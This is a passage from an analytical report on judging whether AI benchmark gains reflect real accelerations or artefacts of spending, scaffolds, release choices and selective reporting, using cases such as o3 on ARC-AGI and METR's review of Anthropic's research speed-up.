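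On a whole benchmark, the gain is more gradual because tasks differ in difficulty. A few attempts are enough for tasks that the model solves often, and each further tenfold increase in attempts adds some that it solves rarely. Scores therefore often rise roughly with the logarithm of spending. A review of capability metrics by METR (2026) gives the early example of AlphaCode, a programming system that solved almost no problems on a single attempt, more than 15% with 1,000 retries and more than 30% with a million.

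A scaffold can also change what information a model retains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning from step to step, and the other turned on compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Enabling both tripled the same model's score. OpenAI says efficiency improved too, so a better scaffold can raise a score without extra spending.

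### One point on an unseen curve

A system therefore has a curve of scores, one for each level of spending. In this invented example, an old and a new system each gain 15 points from every tenfold increase in spending.

| Spending per task | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 55% |
| $10 | 55% | 70% |
| $100 | 70% | 85% |

Suppose the developer announces 85% without saying that it spent $100 a task, and the only public score for the old system is the 40% it reached at $1. Of the apparent 45-point gain, 30 points come from spending 100 times as much. At equal spending, the new system scores 15 points higher, and it reaches any given score for a tenth of the money. If the old system's line continued, it would reach 85% at $1,000 a task, so an undisclosed budget of that size would explain the announced score without a new model.

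In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied the same division to real models. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would do with as few tokens as the older model used, and attributed the rest of its gain to longer reasoning.

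| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Longer reasoning on the MATH problems used up to 30 times as many tokens, which users pay for every time. Most of what looks like a jump between these two models is movement along a curve. The comparison covers only one pair of models from one company, and Ord did not have the data to repeat it for successive generations of reasoning models.

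The slope of the curve depends heavily on the benchmark. In the UK AI Security Institute study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
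|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

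An analyst can use these slopes in the same way as the hidden-compute formula for training. If a new model scores ten points above trend on FrontierMath, about seven times the usual inference spending would explain it, but no plausible token budget would explain the same gap on HealthBench. The FrontierMath slope is a rough estimate because the test had only twelve problems and the gain varied between models by about as much as its average.

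Scores depend on feedback as well as budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it did not. Real users seldom have an answer key, so scores from scaffolds with and without such feedback aren't comparable, even at the same number of tokens.

Real curves, unlike the invented pair, also differ by more than a constant factor in cost. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. They often used fewer tokens on tasks within reach, but that gain was less consistent. If a new model solves tasks that the old one can't solve at any price, no single figure for the fall in cost describes the difference.

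### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles meant to test whether a system can work out rules it has not seen before. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on it in 2020, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. That December, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that a preview of o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 hidden puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize called this a "step-function increase" and argued that more compute could not have taken GPT-4 to the same level.

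According to the published token counts, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, but made 6 attempts at each puzzle at the lower setting and 1,024 at the higher one. The 11.8-point difference between the two scores therefore came from more attempts by the same model, with a gain of about five points for each tenfold increase. An observer who had seen only the 87.5% score would have overstated what o3 could do on a more ordinary budget.

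The 75.7% score was still about 70 points above GPT-4o's and is harder to explain away. Some of it may reflect preparation for the test, since OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize also noted that a large ensemble of low-compute contest programs could by then score 81% on a different hidden set. The score was therefore less of an outlier than the comparison with GPT-4o suggests, though o3, unlike the contest entries, was a general-purpose model.

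o3 had no price yet, so nobody outside OpenAI knew what the runs had cost. ARC Prize used other models' prices to estimate the cost, and twice changed which prices it used. The first two token prices in the table follow from its totals for the 400 public puzzles. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* records the original total, $6,677.

| Estimate made in | Price per million tokens | Lower setting, per puzzle | Higher setting, per puzzle |
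|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,000 |
| March 2025 | about $600 (o1-pro) | $200 | $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $26 | $4,560 |

According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop explained the first revision by saying that o1-pro was closer to o3 in compute use. Ord (2025) remarked that people had told him the price would soon fall, but it had risen tenfold. At the March price, the lower setting would have cost about $20,000 on the 100 hidden puzzles alone, twice the $10,000 limit under which ARC Prize had accepted it for the public leaderboard. One line of ARC Prize's table still shows the March price, while others show the December 2025 price.

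The model and its tokens were the same throughout. On a chart of score against dollars, the point would have moved right by a factor of ten and then most of the way back. Token counts are steadier, but they don't replace dollars in comparisons between systems because a token from a large model costs more to produce than one from a small model.

The o3 that OpenAI sold four months later was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had not trained the public o3 directly on ARC-AGI, had tuned it for chat and products, and did not offer the preview's level of compute. The public o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. ARC Prize left the high-effort result off its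 leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first were the easier ones. A trend line for models that people can use should include the public model's 53%, not the preview's 75.7%.

### Cost per task on ARC-AGI since o3

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and it now reports a cost beside every score.

| System | Period | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
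| OpenAI o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Winner of the ARC Prize contest | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a scaffold by the company Poetiq | late 2025 | 54% | $30 |

The contest figures come from the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) and the last two from ARC Prize's review of the year. The best comparison is between o3 and Opus 4.5, which both cost a little over two dollars a puzzle. The score rose by 35 points in about eight months. Extra spending can't explain that gain. Training aimed at such puzzles might, because all four of the largest American laboratories had begun to report ARC-AGI results. Poetiq got its high score by using a scaffold instead. The Decoder reports that the scaffold later took an unmodified GPT-5.2 to 75%, and one observer objected that the approach was specific to ARC-AGI.

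Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, which limits spending. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score was 91.25% in December 2026, up from 24.03% a year earlier. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard with four GPUs and twelve hours. It used an open-weight model that Frieder had compressed to fit the hardware, several agents that independently wrote and tested programs, another agent that revised their answers, and further training of the weights with reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the combination rather than any single part. Capability per dollar on these puzzles clearly jumped, but an analyst can't attribute the jump to the base model, because the scaffold, the compression and the training all changed with it.

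### Did spending buy longer time horizons?

METR's headline time horizons are meant to show the best a model can do, so METR lets each model spend until its success rate stops rising. In its post introducing a newer metric, the expenditure horizon, METR acknowledges that the time horizon does not fully specify a budget, but says this matters little while agents stop improving at a level of spending well below the cost of human labour (METR, 2026). If the spending needed to reach that plateau has grown quickly, that growth could explain part of the exponential trend in time horizons.

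*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, by Ord, uses a METR chart of time horizon against cost to estimate the hourly cost of AI models. Ord divided the cost of a task at a model's horizon by the hours a person would need for it. At their cheapest, the models ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. They cost much more near the limits of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that METR's trend partly reflected spending that could not keep growing. He also warned that METR had estimated the OpenAI prices from those of o1, an expensive model, and that the chart had too few models to establish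 a firm trend.

In February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that total cost can rise either because tasks are longer or because the model costs more relative to what a person would charge for the same work. A model that does two-hour tasks at twice the price of one-hour tasks is an example of the first, since the longer tasks also take a person twice as long. Progress comes from higher spending only in the second case. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but the charts in the post used invented data.

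A post on Redwood Research's blog then checked METR's records by estimating the cost of each successful attempt from its tokens and comparing it with the human cost of the same task. Near each model's horizon, successful attempts by recent frontier models cost about 3% as much as human work, and the ratio had not risen from model to model. The analysis also counted successes that exceeded a spending cap as failures. With caps from 1/4 down to 1/32 of the human cost, horizons since 2024 still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no cap.

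The two sides disagree by so much partly because they measure different things. Ord's figure is the budget a user has to allow before a model's horizon reaches a given length. It has to cover occasional successes on tasks far longer than the horizon, since those successes push the horizon up. For example, GPT-5 typically spent $1.29 on a successful task of one to two hours, while Ord's method implies a budget above $10. Redwood estimated that Ord's method overstates costs by 9 to 64 times.

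Redwood's 3% is probably too low for a typical task, because models tend to succeed on the cheap ones. Including failures considerably raised the cost of o1-preview, o1 and o3, but hardly changed that of most other models. The test with spending caps avoids most of this bias because it counts against a model every task it fails or does too expensively. It is the best evidence in the dispute, and it suggests that higher spending relative to human labour did not produce the recent growth in time horizons. However, it uses list prices, and scaffolds differed between models.

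### How fast a fixed level of performance gets cheaper

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) added that Ord had looked only at models that were state of the art when they came out. Once a model reaches a level of performance, the cost of matching it falls, and Epoch AI very roughly estimates the fall at five- to tenfold a year. Costs fall because developers train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones and train models to reason more briefly, and because chips and the software that runs models improve.

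A claimed break in price has to beat this rate. In the invented example, the new system reaches each score for a tenth of the old price. If it came out a year after the old one, that drop would be at the fast end of normal. If it came out three months later, when prices have usually fallen only 1.5- to 1.8-fold, the drop would be a candidate for a break. The rate applies to levels that models have already reached, and setting a new record can cost more each year even while last year's record gets cheaper to match.

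Epoch AI is cautious about its estimate. It considers its older data on price trends a poor guide here because they leave out reasoning models and are unusually likely to be distorted by developers training for the benchmarks. Small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so part of the apparent fall in price may not carry over to real work.

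Comparing list prices per token can make a task seem more expensive when its cost has fallen. o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to do the same in December. That is almost nine times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that GPT-5.2 cost 40% more per token than GPT-5.1, and that OpenAI said it would still lower the total cost of complex tasks by using fewer tokens. That holds for any task on which GPT-5.2 uses at least 29% fewer tokens.

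A list price also leaves out failed attempts. METR's review describes a measure that includes them, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in five costs $5 per correct answer. One that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds three times in four costs $4 per correct answer. The measure assumes that the user can tell a correct answer from a wrong one and try again.

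### What evaluators control, and what they can't

The simplest control is to give every model the same token budget, which stops developers from raising a score by using more tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models use large budgets better than older ones, so a small budget can hide much of their advantage and make a real break look smaller. A tight limit on attempts may have had a similar effect in WeirdML, which showed no acceleration. Evaluators sometimes still need a cap. The UK AI Security Institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens in one of its series because, without the limit, they succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. A token budget also treats tokens from large and small models as equal.

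Common scaffolds have a similar problem. ARC Prize runs models on its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, with a common scaffold it calls the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. The same model scored 99.9% in a different setup, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter, and OpenAI highlighted that figure, EconoTimes (2026) reports. The higher score is the relevant one for a claim about what a system can now do, but a trend needs scores for old and new models from the same setup. Adding 99.9% to a series of Standard results would create a 37-point jump caused by the change in setup rather than by a new model.

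In one evaluation that Costa describes, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) fixed the scaffold, set budgets in weighted tokens (some kinds of token counted for more than others), used tasks that developers had not seen, and measured the cost of the whole run. These controls make the models in that evaluation comparable with one another, but comparing them with earlier models would require running the earlier models under the same rules.

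Publishing the whole curve avoids having to choose a budget. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and connects a model's results at different levels of reasoning effort. An earlier version showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which would have excluded Astra's $26,000 result. Such caps need to rise with frontier spending, or the chart will gradually exclude the most expensive models.

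METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person and an AI agent would make equal progress on the same problem. Below that budget, the agent makes more progress for the same money. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that people spend about $2,500 on labour for each 1% gain in speed. METR then spent more than $10,000 running agents on a version that people had already improved many times, and estimated expenditure horizons between zero and about $3,000. When it reran the programs that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had produced, their apparent gains turned out to be noise. Computing for experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which a chart of only the agents' token costs would have left out.

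The method needs a human curve, which METR calls highly uncertain, and it stops working once agents beat people at every budget. An agent's curve also depends on how evaluators measure it. METR notes that a model's score partway through a long run is not equivalent to its score on a short budget, because a model that knows it has little to spend may choose a different strategy.

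## Which models are reported and which are fitted

Equal budgets and common scaffolds make individual results comparable, but a trend also depends on which results it includes. Developers decide which models to release, when to release them and which benchmark scores to publish. Analysts then decide which of those models to fit and how many measures of capability to test. Any of these choices can create an apparent break in the trend when models are improving at a steady rate, or hide a real one.

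### Why records are lucky

A measured score is a model's true level plus some error. Models with a favourable error are more likely to set a record, so a series that keeps only records overstates the frontier. Suppose a company's models all have a true score of 150 and the errors have a standard deviation of two points. The best of two models will score 151.1 on average, the best of five 152.3 and the best of ten 153.1. A company that went from two releases in one half-year to ten in the next would therefore appear to gain two points, even though its models' true scores had not changed.

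A constant overstatement raises the whole line without bending it. The overstatement grows when companies release more models at about the same level, and when the newest models have noisier scores, which is common because few benchmarks are hard enough for them. Both are most likely at the recent end of a chart, where analysts look for breaks.

Models can set records by tiny margins. In Epoch AI's list of non-reasoning models, the ECI record rose five times between June 2024 and February 2025, by 0.6 to 2.7 points each time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash set the record in December 2024 with 135.2, but its error range of 124.3 to 136.9 includes the scores of the previous four record-holders. With slightly different benchmarks, the list would have contained different models.

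A record score set by luck also keeps later models off the chart. If true ability rises by one point per release and one model scores four points too high by luck, none of the next four models is likely to beat it. The chart then shows a jump followed by a pause, even though true ability rose at a steady rate.

### Release dates and published benchmarks

More frequent releases can look like faster progress even if every score is exact. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 12 points a year. If the company releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average three months old and three points behind the internal one. With monthly releases, the average lag is half a month, which is half a point. In the year of the switch, the average public score rises by 14.5 points instead of 12, and an analyst could mistake this for a 20% acceleration.

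Developers also choose which scores to publish. Suppose a model is exactly on trend, and its scores on ten benchmarks scatter around their expected values with a standard deviation of four points. If the developer publishes only the three scores furthest above their expected values, they will average 4.3 points above trend. An index that uses whatever scores developers publish has this problem, but an outside tester who runs every model on the same benchmarks avoids it.

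Public series can also leave out strong models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. A trend fitted to released models would miss any progress that appeared only in unreleased ones.

### Testing many measures

Testing many measures causes false alarms, just as searching many dates does. An analyst who tests twenty independent measures at the 5% level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of finding at least one break when nothing has changed. With five measures, the chance is 23%. Real measures of AI capability overlap, so the chance is lower, but still above 5% unless all the measures are effectively the same. An analyst who also searches each measure for the most striking date has to allow for both searches.

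The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.25%, or an excess of about 3.0 standard errors instead of 2.0. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5% even if the measures overlap, but it misses more real breaks.

Readers can correct for multiple tests only if they know how many measures the analyst tried. Epoch AI tested four and reported all of them, including WeirdML, which showed no acceleration. If each test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least three false alarms would be about 1 in 2,000. But the three measures that showed acceleration all focus on programming and mathematics, so they are not independent, and the true chance is higher. If Epoch AI had published only one of the three, outsiders could not have made even this rough calculation.

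### Building a fairer series

In its comparison of candidate curves, Epoch AI prepared the data for each measure in four ways, and each way has its own weakness.

| Series | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Records at release | Every model that beat all earlier ones | Keeps lucky scores |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Companies decide which models count as main releases |
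| Daily maximum | Best score available on each day | Frequent releases look like faster progress |
| Daily interpolation | Straight lines between successive records | Keeps lucky scores |

Daily interpolation fixes the release-frequency problem. In the example of a company that improves by 12 points a year, the lines between releases rise at that rate whether the releases come monthly or twice a year. But interpolation also turns a handful of models into hundreds of daily values, and ordinary error formulas would treat each value as new information. So Epoch AI tested the stability of its daily series by removing blocks of consecutive days, a tenth of the data at a time.

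Using named releases reduces the effect of lucky scores because they include models that fell short of the record. Using all releases reduces it further, but mixes small, cheap models with large ones. If a company starts to release more small models, the average score can fall while the frontier rises. The analyst then needs to use the working formula, which has a term for cost, or fit a separate line for each model size.

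Naming the measure in advance also helps. It is too late to do this for a break already visible on a chart, but an analyst can write down the index, the set of models and the threshold before the next release, then test whether the break persists. Benchmarks held out of the original analysis serve the same purpose, provided developers have not trained on them. If a break also appears on those benchmarks, tuning to the original ones is unlikely to have caused it.

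### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic's AI research had sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an eleven-week review of training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and benchmark results for released and unreleased models, along with about fifteen interviews. METR published its conclusions on 5 November.

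METR defines acceleration as the later growth rate divided by the earlier one. For a score that rises linearly, the growth rate is the slope. For a quantity that grows exponentially, it is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026). Going from threefold to ninefold growth a year is therefore an acceleration of ln 9 / ln 3 = 2, not 3.

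On the AECI, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). But the interval reflects only the uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and the lowest would mean almost no acceleration.

The choice of earlier period matters because the earlier rate is the denominator. If the later rate is 29 points a year, an earlier rate of 12 gives a ratio of 2.4, and one of 18 gives 1.6. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR acknowledged that Anthropic's comparatively slow past growth could have made METR's estimate too high. Anthropic's safety policy uses a stricter baseline. It compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed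 much to the research, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A company's fastest rate is higher than its average, so this baseline gives a lower ratio.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) Internal models extend the series beyond the latest public release, and a few high scores at the end of a short series have a large effect on the fitted slope.

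The choice of benchmarks can push the ratio either way. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. If the index doesn't fully correct for saturation, new models' gains look too small and the later slope is too low. Training too closely to the benchmarks, which METR also listed as a possible source of error, makes the later slope too high.

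Including models from all developers reduced the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. If the later rate is still 29 points a year, the earlier rate was about 21, so the rest of the industry may already have been improving faster than Anthropic before October 2025. The later rate could also be lower with other companies' models included. METR offered two explanations for the gap between the ratios. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, in which case some of its measured acceleration is not real progress. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case 1.9 could be the better guide to Anthropic's progress.

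METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. That range is close to the spread across analysis choices, and it extends much lower than the interval for the AECI alone. METR also guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, which *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes.

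### What outsiders cannot check

METR's judgment also relied on evidence the public cannot see. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say when redactions affected its findings. The full report has about 100 pages, and the public version leaves out intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

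Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This may have removed the strongest evidence of acceleration, because competitors would want to know about a new method that works very well. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed at least one rival explanation too. One of its researchers told METR that they favoured a cause other than AI, which the published version does not name.

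Outsiders can therefore replot the AECI points and try other break dates, but they can't check whether the hidden measures also doubled. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but there are no public compute figures to test this. Anthropic also declined a few requests for data and dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

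METR disclosed possible influences on its work. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

Companies can also report selectively by how they word an uncertain number. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration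 of 1.97.

The estimate of 1.97 was just below two, where Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed the threshold. An estimate of 1.97 can't establish which side of two the true value is on, and "about two" would have conveyed the uncertainty better.

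### Two labs with one speed-up each

The blogger nostalgebraist dates OpenAI's speed-up to 2024 and Anthropic's to late 2025, and objects to treating the later one as a second acceleration of the whole industry. Each company's slope on the public ECI roughly doubled, and only once. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either speed-up, so after both rates doubled, it was again faster and took over the frontier.

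In an invented example, Lab A improves by 6 points a year until year 1 and by 12 a year afterwards, while Lab B improves by 8 points a year until year 2 and by 16 a year afterwards. An industry chart can show two accelerations even though each lab accelerates only once.

| Year | Lab A | Lab B | Industry frontier | Frontier gain in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 106 | 103 | 106 | 6 |
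| 2 | 118 | 111 | 118 | 12 |
| 3 | 130 | 127 | 130 | 12 |
| 4 | 142 | 143 | 143 | 13 |
| 5 | 154 | 159 | 159 | 16 |

The frontier speeds up once after year 1 and again late in year 3, when Lab B overtakes Lab A. Neither lab changes its rate at the second speed-up; Lab B's rate doubled almost two years earlier. Multiplying the two doublings would suggest that the industry sped up fourfold, but its rate rises from 6 to 16 points a year, or 2.7-fold. Lab B's own ratio is 2.0, while the frontier's second speed-up is only 1.3-fold. METR's figures of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 with all developers included follow the same pattern, though METR's two explanations could also produce it.

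A frontier can bend upwards even if no lab speeds up, because it is the highest of several lines and becomes steeper when a steeper line overtakes a flatter one. Similarly, a total can grow faster even if none of its parts does. Todd points out that the combined revenue growth of AI companies has been moving towards Anthropic's long-run rate of about tenfold a year as Anthropic becomes a larger share of the total. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic starts with a tenth of combined revenue and that both companies grow at constant rates, Anthropic tenfold a year and OpenAI 3.5-fold. The total then grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

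Which series to use depends on the claim. Anthropic's promises concern its own progress, so its own trend is the relevant one. Nostalgebraist's argument does not lower the 1.9 for that trend, but it does affect forecasts for the industry. If Anthropic's break was a late version of OpenAI's, for example because the two companies scaled up reinforcement learning at different times, it may be a one-off change that other companies have already made. In that case, a forecaster who counted it as a second industry acceleration and expected a third would overestimate the pace of progress.

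### A jump, a faster rate or both

The Mythos models raise a different objection, because a trend line without a jump has to be steeper to fit data that contain one. LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways, including with no trend lines, with public models only, and with only the largest model family of each period. A substantial jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the points quite well. The ratio was 1.69 if the slope changed ten weeks after the jump, to give researchers time to use the new model.

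These ratios differ from 1.9 largely because the jump accounts for part of the gain. Suppose Anthropic improved by 15 points a year for six months, jumped by the 5.8 points that Anthropic measured for Mythos Preview in April, and then improved by about 24 points a year (1.63 times 15) for another six months. The total gain is 25.5 points, or 1.7 times a normal year's progress. More than half of the extra 10.5 points comes from the jump, which need not happen again, so a forecaster who extended the year's average rate would be too optimistic.

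METR's case against a jump with no change in slope depends on the scores of later models. If Mythos Preview had only raised the level, later models should have followed a line parallel to the old trend, rising about 15 points a year. The public Mythos models released up to September roughly did so. Mowshowitz writes that the public scores alone are consistent with such a jump, but that the internal models in METR's chart rule it out because they continue to pull away from the old trend. dprkay agrees that METR has rebutted it. However, the argument relies on a few unreleased models that outsiders cannot test. Two of them, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points away from them. dprkay thinks they are other versions of the same underlying models, in which case they add little independent evidence.

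METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle whether there was also a jump. dprkay suggests it may mean only that compute did not start to grow faster, which would rule out one cause of a steeper slope but not a single unusually large model. Another possibility is that Mythos Preview was on the compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. Opus 4.7 would then look weak because Anthropic used less compute on it, and Mythos Preview would look like a jump by comparison.

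The slope also depends on which model family is fitted. A line through recent Opus models alone rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. These rates can't both last, because Opus would soon overtake the larger models. dprkay suggests that Opus is rising faster partly because it has been catching up by learning from Mythos outputs, in which case a fit to Opus alone would overstate the long-term rate.

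dprkay concludes that METR is probably right about the current rate but that for much of 2026 the acceleration was closer to 1.5, and also allows that the whole pattern could be noise. These accounts will be hard to separate with public scores. Rates of 24 and 29 points a year differ by about two and a half points after six months, which is little more than the typical error in a single model's score.

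## Telling a real break from its rival explanations

A model can land well above a trend for several reasons, and a single result seldom shows which one applies. But each explanation implies something different about later models, so an analyst can write down these predictions when the surprising result appears and check them against each new release.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Next models at ordinary cost | Other signs |
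|---|---|---|
| Real efficiency gain | Stay on the higher line or keep pulling away from the old one | The company's cheaper models improve too |
| Extra compute or spending | Return to the old line | Prices, tokens per task or answer times rise with the score |
| Catch-up after a stall | Improve quickly, then slow to the earlier long-run rate | A line through the years before the stall passes near the new models |
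| Measurement artefact | Stay high, but only on this measure | Other measures of the same models show no break |
| Selective reporting | Scatter around the old line once the chart includes every model | Outside testers measure lower scores |

"Ordinary cost" means the cost expected from the old trend. A developer that keeps raising its budget faster than before can score above the old capability trend for years without becoming more efficient, so a second high score is weak evidence of a real break unless its cost is known.

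*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* made a prediction of this kind about Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. If Anthropic's extra compute had caused the jump, progress would slow in future models as compute returned to trend, though perhaps to a pace still faster than before the jump. The post also raised the possibility that Anthropic tuned its models more heavily to its internal benchmarks. In that case, Anthropic's own index should show larger gains than Epoch AI's, and the difference should persist in later models.

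Catch-up is the hardest explanation to rule out because it produces a real break in one company's series. The new models are better, they stay better, and an outside test confirms it. Catch-up differs from a lasting acceleration only in how long the fast progress continues.

More than one explanation can be true of the same result. OpenAI's o3 preview had a very large budget on ARC-AGI and had trained on public puzzles from the benchmark, but it was also a much stronger system than GPT-4o. For such a result, it helps to estimate how much of the gap in scores is left after subtracting what the budget would explain.

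### Putting probabilities on the explanations

Bayes' rule combines these predictions with what the analyst believed beforehand. In this invented example, a developer reports a score well above trend and discloses nothing about its cost. Before seeing the score, the analyst gave a probability of 0.10 to a real break, 0.40 to a large undisclosed rise in spending, and 0.50 to neither, in which case a gap could come only from noise or selective reporting. The analyst thinks a real break would produce a gap this large 60% of the time, extra spending 20%, and noise or selective reporting 4%.

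Multiplying each prior by its chance, and dividing by the sum of the products, gives the new probabilities.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of such a gap | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real break | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.375 |
| Extra spending | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Noise or selection | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.125 |

A real break is now almost four times as probable as it was, but extra spending is still the most likely explanation. Extra spending started out four times as probable as a real break, and the gap fits a real break only three times better than it fits extra spending.

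Some months later the developer releases a second model, also on the higher line, and this time discloses that it cost no more than the models on the old trend. The analyst gives this result a probability of 0.50 if the break was real and 0.05 under either other explanation. The probability of a real break rises to 0.86, leaving 0.11 for extra spending and 0.03 for noise or selection.

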